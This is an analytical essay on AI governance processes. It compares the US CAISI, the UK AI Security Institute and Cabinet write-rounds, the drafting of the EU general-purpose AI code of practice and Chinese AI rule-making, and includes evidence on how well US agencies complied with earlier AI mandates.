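Car safety may be a closer comparison than medicine. The Associated Press notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. American carmakers certify their own cars and don't need approval for each model, but the agency can order a recall if it finds a defect. It can also test a car without the maker's consent by buying one. CAISI can do the same with AI models already on sale, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one, and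 it can't order a recall.

An agency of this kind would be easier to set up than an FDA for AI, because nobody would have to prove a model safe in advance. It would suit dangers that become visible in time to be fixed, but it would be much less suitable for a model that might cause a catastrophe soon after release, or inside the developer's offices before release.

### How far agencies carried out earlier AI mandates

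Any AI regulator that Congress created would still have to carry out Congress's instructions. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines how well federal agencies carried out three earlier measures: Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020.

The researchers read the three texts line by line and found 45 requirements that had no deadline or were past it. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

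| Measure | Implemented | Could not be confirmed either way | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

The study reports that agencies implemented 11 of the 45 requirements, but its figure of 27 percent corresponds to 12, the only number that fits the other totals. With either number, the public could not check whether agencies had met most of the requirements. Agencies may have done some of that work without publishing it, so the study does not show that they ignored those requirements.

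The clear failures concern federal AI expertise. Congress had given the government's personnel office until July 2022 to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed, but the office had done neither. Lawrence and colleagues cite research showing that in 2020 about 60 percent of new American PhDs in machine learning went into industry, 24 percent into academia and less than 2 percent into government.

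The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans that listed their authority over AI. The order did not name the agencies, so the researchers chose 41 that it probably covered. Eighteen months after the deadline, only five of those had published a plan. The Energy Department's plan had "None" in every section.

This part of the study is a rough test of whether an established regulator handles a new technology better. The health department, which contains the FDA, produced the most thorough plan. It found 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and proposed four regulatory actions. The Transportation Department, which contains the FAA, published nothing. Both have regulated dangerous products for decades, so experience alone can't explain the difference. The health department had already been writing its own AI strategy, and the FDA had an action plan for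 AI in medical devices.

Later results were better. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined the duties that followed from Biden's order. By October 2024, 86 percent of large agencies had published either a plan for complying with the new AI rules or a statement that they did not use AI. The paper compares this with the 12 percent that had published plans under the 2019 order. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the earlier group included small agencies and the earlier plans had to answer harder questions about legal authority.

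Some of the later compliance was also weak. Agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer, but 89 percent of those they announced already had another main job, such as running the agency's computer systems. About two thirds of the agencies that filed plans reported barriers, most often a shortage of money, expertise or technical infrastructure. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found that only about half of agencies were on time.

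Nobody seems to have repeated the full line-by-line count since, but newer results cover similar duties. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put risk controls on their most consequential uses of AI or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that a handful were still working to comply. The Homeland Security and Justice departments were also late in publishing lists of the AI they use. The Small Business Administration did not comply with the law requiring such a list until spring 2026, according to GAO findings reported by FedScoop, though it had used AI since at least 2021.

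Agencies got much better at publishing AI documents when the White House set deadlines and paid attention. But publishing documents is far easier than testing a frontier model, and White House attention can speed up a late report more readily than it can fill a specialist's position.

### Do new agencies give outsiders more influence?

An agency that lacks specialists may have to borrow them. This leads to an argument that outsiders have more influence over a new agency than over an established one:

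1. A new agency has too few staff to develop its own policies and tests.
2. People outside it, especially in companies, know more about the technology.
3. It has no settled procedure for weighing their advice against anyone else's.
4. Outsiders' advice is therefore more likely to become the agency's policy.

CAISI fits the first premise well, but a shortage of staff can also reduce outsiders' influence, because somebody has to read a proposal, check it and carry it out. Lawrence and colleagues cite a study of 22,000 rules that went through OIRA, the White House regulatory office. It found that vacancies, heavy workloads and too few staff delayed even the president's priorities. CAISI may similarly have nobody free to work on a think tank's proposal, even if the proposal is good.

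Some direct evidence supports the second premise. A former federal official told CyberScoop in May 2026 (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that when the intelligence agencies and others examined earlier models, the process involved "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies. The companies explained what they expected a model to do, which gave them considerable influence, since a tester who relies on the developer's description tends to test what the developer points out.

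The same official said that the government now felt prepared to take a model and test it without such help. That would weaken the second premise, but the official was anonymous, had left government and was passing on what the administration said about itself. The government may also feel prepared without being so. Transformer reports that in July, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published account of Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by British government testers and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish.

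The British institute is as young as CAISI, so these results suggest that money and staff matter more than age. Companies have also been building up their own teams of experts, and a government tester has to keep up with several of them. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the Microsoft team that attacks AI systems to find their flaws, told CyberScoop that in 2019 the team was just him and a few other specialists. It is now much larger and includes experts in psychology, linguistics and biological weapons.

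The third premise is true of CAISI, but its lack of procedure does not help all outsiders equally. CAISI wants to examine developers' unreleased models, and developers can stop cooperating, whereas a university researcher can offer only a good idea. At the FDA, public procedures give that researcher at least a right to comment and sometimes a right to sue. A new agency is therefore likely to be most open to the companies it tests and to the few independent experts its staff already know and trust.

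### Boeing and the FAA

A critic could reply that established regulators also depend on industry. Drug companies run the trials that the FDA relies on, and their fees supply nearly half of its budget. Federal law lets the FAA authorise an aircraft manufacturer's employees to check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. The FAA could not easily replace them, because it would need to hire thousands of engineers who know each aircraft as well as its designers do.

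Such an arrangement failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and FAA officials did not fully understand the change when they certified the aircraft. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts.

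The FAA had sixty years of experience, a strong statute and tens of thousands of employees, but it still depended on what Boeing told it. The hand-holding that the former official described may therefore be more a normal result of regulating complicated products than a sign that the agency is new. If so, CAISI would rely heavily on developers even with the FAA's budget.

But the FAA had the power to act on its mistake. It grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, later than most other countries, and kept it grounded for 20 months. It also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and took over the job itself. Congress then tightened the rules on delegation. CAISI has no delegated authority to take back from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the companies were always free to judge the safety of their own models.

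The objection therefore refutes the claim that only new agencies depend on outsiders' knowledge, but not the narrower claim that a company has more power over an agency that can't punish it for withholding information. That difference in power comes from the law, and Congress could remove it while the agency was still new.

### Is influence over a weak agency worth having?

Another objection is that outsiders can easily influence CAISI but may not gain much by doing so. The June order left the center out, and Transformer reports that it was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

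Easy access to an agency can be worth less than it seems, as some invented figures show. Suppose a safety group has a 50 percent chance of getting CAISI to adopt a test for deception, and a bad result has a 4 percent chance of delaying a dangerous model's release. The group's overall chance of delaying the release is 2 percent. At a regulator with the power to block a release, the group might have only a 5 percent chance of getting the test adopted, but a bad result might have a 60 percent chance of causing a delay. Its overall chance would then be 3 percent.

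Sacks seems to have understood this, since he called the president when he wanted to stop the May order. Companies with similar access have little need to influence CAISI, so its openness may most benefit researchers and small groups who have no better way to influence policy. A 2 percent chance is still worth having for them if the test takes little work to write.

CAISI also has more influence than its legal powers give it. A developer may fix a flaw that testers report simply because it doesn't want the flaw in its product. According to Reuters, CAISI has some part in the voluntary framework, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't judge how large that part is.

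Early influence could also become more valuable if Congress strengthens the agency. In the invented example, a law that made developers act on CAISI's results might raise the chance that they do so from 4 percent to 60 percent. The group's chance of success would then be 30 percent if CAISI were still as likely to adopt its test. Adoption would probably become harder, though, because companies would start to fight over every test. A test that CAISI already used would be more likely to survive than one proposed afterwards, and its writers would know the staff.

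Congress is considering several ways to strengthen the center. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more authority. Transformer reports that some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense department, partly because Commerce's job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety testing. The Energy Department already has national-security laboratories and supercomputers.

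Obernolte and Lori Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million for CAISI and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would have had to use a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice. CAISI would not have had to test every model itself, much as the FAA reduces its own workload by delegating. It would still have needed enough in-house experts to notice when an auditor had missed something, and the power to withdraw that auditor's licence.

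## The same process in Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI, but it has no founding statute either, and developers give it unreleased models voluntarily. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won a large majority, yet by early December 2026 ministers had not introduced a frontier AI bill. This delay is harder to explain than the American one, because a British government that controls the House of Commons faces no filibuster or presidential veto and can pass almost any law its ministers agree on.

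### How British ministers clear a proposal

Once the Cabinet or one of its committees has made a decision, every minister has to defend it in public. This convention, collective responsibility, gives ministers a strong reason to object beforehand. Under the government's *Cabinet Manual* (2011), a proposal needs colleagues' agreement if, for example, it affects more than one department or is likely to attract significant public criticism, and a frontier AI bill would meet both conditions.

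Ministers usually agree by letter, in a process called a write-round. The minister who wants a decision writes to the chair of the relevant Cabinet committee and normally allows at least six working days for replies. Colleagues copy their replies to the prime minister and the rest of the committee. The chair then confirms whether they have agreed and on what conditions, or calls a meeting if the matter is still unsettled.

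A bill needs this consent from two committees, the one responsible for the policy and the one that manages the government's legislation. The Treasury nearly has a veto over policies that cost money, because other ministers will not agree to them unless Treasury ministers do. If the Treasury objects, only the prime minister or the full Cabinet can settle the dispute. Ministers also need consent for their amendments to bills and for their position on any bill that a backbencher introduces.

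PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays* reports complaints from officials that write-rounds can hold up decisions for several weeks, even though departments have usually settled their disagreements before the letters go out. Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, called the procedure the "bane of every minister's life" but thought abolishing it would leave ministers "blindsided". Charlotte Pickles, who runs the think tank Re:State, suggested treating a minister who misses the deadline as having consented. That would speed up decisions, but it would also give whoever makes a proposal a reason to send it out at a busy time.

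Outsiders see almost none of this. When asked whether the procedure had changed since the election, the Cabinet Office replied that successive administrations had not disclosed such details (Oppong-Asare, 2025, *Government Departments*). The government has since started a programme to speed up collective agreement, but *Collective Responsibility* (Thomas-Symonds, 2026) does not say what it has changed. The 2011 manual may therefore be out of date on some points. Officials hope to publish a new edition in early 2027 (Romeo, 2026, *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB*).

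### How outsiders shaped the AI Security Institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different purpose. The government announced the taskforce in March 2023 and in April provided £100 million to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. The announcement focused on national capability and on using AI in the economy and public services.

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research-funding agency, advised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on setting up the taskforce. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI". By September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused on the risks of advanced models. Its advisers included Paul Christiano, who later joined the American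 institute. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November, and Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The government announced the taskforce a month before Hogarth published his essay, so the essay did not create it. Outsiders more plausibly changed what the taskforce did, since the body Hogarth ran in September was noticeably different from the one ministers had described in April. But Sunak had other reasons to turn to safety. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and he wanted a subject on which Britain could lead. He may have chosen Hogarth because he already wanted the taskforce to work on safety. The Cabinet papers that could show whether he did will normally stay closed until the 2040s.

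The taskforce was also easy to set up. It needed the prime minister's support and the Treasury's money, but no Act of Parliament.

### The frontier AI bill that did not appear

Ministers repeated Labour's promise in the 2024 King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned legislation, and again at London Tech Week in June 2025. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* found that after a year in office they had not even published a consultation. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, noted that the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill. It listed 37 bills, including one that would let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July.

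ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, tried to get Parliament to act instead. In the spring of 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea.

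On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security by subverting or displacing the human authorities responsible. Officials could not easily confirm that a system meets this definition before it exists, which is presumably why the bill would also let them restrict "precursors".

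*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. The group included 15 former ministers but made up only about one in twenty members of Parliament's two houses. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would make little progress beyond its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, which was scheduled for 13 November. The government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, so backbenchers' bills rarely become law without its help.

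ControlAI thus wrote a bill that no one in government wanted. Its campaign may still have made ministers take the subject more seriously, which is the usual purpose of such bills.

In the autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but probably not a prosecution. Narayan's argument also has little bearing on the models that worry Parliament most, which American companies train abroad and British people use.

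Ministers may have had other reasons for waiting. Disputes over AI and copyright had dominated the last stages of an earlier data bill, and an AI bill would have given peers another chance to raise them. Britain also depends on foreign models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. A minister responsible for economic growth could have cited such delays as an objection in a write-round. Perhaps nobody ever circulated a bill for colleagues to reject.

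In October the government sought some of the same powers another way, by adding a clause to the cybersecurity bill. According to Smith, who opposes the clause, it would let ministers inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models, with penalties for refusal. Smith complains that it came at the last stage for substantial amendments and left Parliament about a day to examine it. Ministers would have had to clear the amendment with one another first, so the Cabinet's committees probably had more time with the text than Parliament did.

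A cyberattack then moved AI up the prime minister's agenda. In late November hackers disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said they had used AI tools. The AI Security Institute also told him that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the *Financial Times* as saying AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. The outside specialists Sunak had brought in were now officials, and their successors could write to the prime minister directly.

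On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A colleague who wants the committee to block an AI measure will have to persuade him. But he wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree common principles before Britain passes its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gives November 2027 as the target for that agreement and reports that the government has no timetable for a bill.

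### The European Union's code of practice

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has a more formal version of the write-round called an interservice consultation. The department in charge of a text sends it to the Commission's lawyers and to every other department with a legitimate interest. The departments usually have about ten working days to agree, comment or object, and silence normally counts as agreement, much as Pickles suggested for Britain. If officials can't resolve an objection, it goes to the commissioners, who can decide by majority, so a single department can delay a text but can't stop it alone.

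The Commission, however, had outsiders write its most detailed rules on frontier models, which are in a code of practice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the code sets out how to fulfil them. The code is not legally binding, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

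The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An opening consultation received nearly 430 submissions. The European Commission says participants could comment on each draft in meetings or send written comments within two weeks.

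| Version | Published | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline for participants to discuss |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Clearer wording, more detail and more attention to proportionality |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | A simpler structure; large-scale discrimination moved from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights |

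The drafters had about three weeks between receiving written comments on the first draft and publishing the second. They acknowledged in the *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this had made them concentrate on clarifications. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the feedback as "insightful and instructive", but says little about whose comments led to which changes.

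The Commission and representatives of the member states endorsed the finished code in August 2025. Other Commission departments could presumably comment informally during the drafting, but by the formal decision they could do little except accept or reject the experts' text.

Participants in the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice disagreed about whose comments influenced it. The trade association CCIA called the drafting a unique opportunity for stakeholders to help shape the code. Companies complained more about the code's content than about their access to the drafters. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The Observatory argues that large technology companies weakened the code, partly because model developers had dedicated workshops with the drafters and civil society groups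 did not. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) adds that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

Some of this inequality came from the AI Act itself. It says the AI Office may invite developers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process", as quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. A reasonable argument for the difference is that developers know which tests they can carry out, but they also have an interest in exaggerating how hard other tests would be.

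Because the drafts are public, the charge that the code was weakened is much easier to check than it would be in Britain. Meta objected to the second draft, and the third draft made fewer risks compulsory. That order of events fits the Observatory's account but does not show that Meta or any other company caused the change. The drafters may have concluded that discrimination did not fit the Act's definition of a "systemic risk" well, and the Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules at the time. Loss of control, the risk that AI safety groups care about most, stayed on the compulsory list in both the third draft and the final code.

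In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that developers had "obtained important concessions", but that he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic agreed to sign the code, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

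Companies can refuse to sign the code, just as they can stay out of Trump's June framework. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it, and it gave up the simplest way to show compliance. An American developer that ignores the framework, by contrast, breaks no federal rule.

### How Chinese rules take shape

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that China makes AI rules through a roundabout process, even though its leaders can overrule any ministry. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a funnel with four layers: real-world problems; the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party; debate among scholars, companies and journalists; and the party and state bureaucracies. An idea can pass through these layers in any order and may go through some of them more than once.

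The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content and answers to the party leadership, has drafted most of the binding rules. Scholars at universities and state think tanks publish proposals, advise the drafters and comment on drafts. Other ministries with a stake in a rule may also sign it. The top leaders set the broad aims and can intervene at any point, but they don't seem to write most of the clauses.

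Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the contents of two finished rules back to their sources. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, grew out of the Communist Party's fear that apps such as ByteDance's Toutiao, rather than party editors, were deciding what news people read. But they also protect delivery workers from the algorithms that manage them. Sheehan links this protection to a September 2020 magazine investigation into how delivery platforms pushed drivers to ride dangerously fast. This is fairly good evidence of outside influence, because workers' schedules had little to do with the party's original worry.

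China's rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, cover deepfakes and similar media. Zao, an app that let people put their own faces into film scenes, had alarmed the public in 2019. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name than "deepfake", and the regulators adopted it. They were unlikely to choose that phrase on their own, so Tencent very probably influenced the vocabulary. It is harder to show that the company softened the duties, which include labelling some synthetic content and checking users' identities.

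Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final rules in July. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final rules only required them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy, and exempted systems they did not offer to the public in China. The Cyberspace Administration had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies issued the final rules, including the science ministry and the main economic planning agency. Agencies responsible for growth had probably asked for changes in return for their signatures, much as an American department does during clearance. Companies and legal scholars had also criticised the draft, and the published texts don't show which criticism mattered most.

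Chinese scholars have also drafted complete AI laws, but a finished text was not enough to get one passed in China either. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, published a model AI law in 2023, and a group of law professors published another in 2024. The government had planned to send the legislature a draft law, but its 2025 legislative plan no longer included one.

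China's best-documented measure on frontier risks is the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Computer-security officials prepared version 2.0 with research institutes and companies, and a national standards committee published it in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and includes a principle on preventing loss of control. Five months earlier, Xi Jinping had told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking group, that AI brought unprecedented risks. A professor of AI briefed the session.

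This suggests that scientists had a route to the leadership, but it doesn't show that any of them got loss of control added to the framework. Nobody seems to have traced where the framework's clauses came from, as Sheehan did for the earlier rules. The committee may have followed Xi's lead, or scholars may have persuaded both. Sheehan's cases are also limited, because he started with finished rules and would rarely have come across proposals that officials rejected. His work is much better evidence that outsiders can influence Chinese rules than of how often they succeed.

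### Who can write, block and see the text

| | Who holds the pen | Who can block | How outsiders enter | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | A White House office or an agency | The president; agencies can delay | Private meetings, calls, formal requests for ideas | Usually only the signed text, plus leaks |
| British government bill | The lead department and government lawyers | Cabinet colleagues, especially the Treasury, then Parliament | Appointments, meetings, campaigns among MPs | The bill and debates, but not ministers' objections |
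| EU code of practice | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office | The Commission and member states; companies can refuse to sign | Working groups, written comments, workshops for developers | Every draft, but not all comments or meetings |
| Chinese AI rule | Usually the Cyberspace Administration | Party leaders; ministries can probably delay | Scholarship, press reports, advice to drafters, comments | Often one draft and the final text |

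The EU's process was the most visible, but even there it was hard to tell who had taken part. Mateus Carvalho sent the AI Office a formal request for documents to find out which civil society groups had contributed and how. An outsider in Britain could send a similar request about a write-round, but ministers would probably refuse it to keep their discussions private.

Drafting the text brought very different amounts of influence in these cases. ControlAI wrote a complete bill, but no minister had to act on it. The EU's experts wrote their code under a law that required the AI Office to encourage one and gave companies a reason to follow it. Their text therefore had an official use before they began drafting, whereas Sobel would have had to persuade ministers to take up his.
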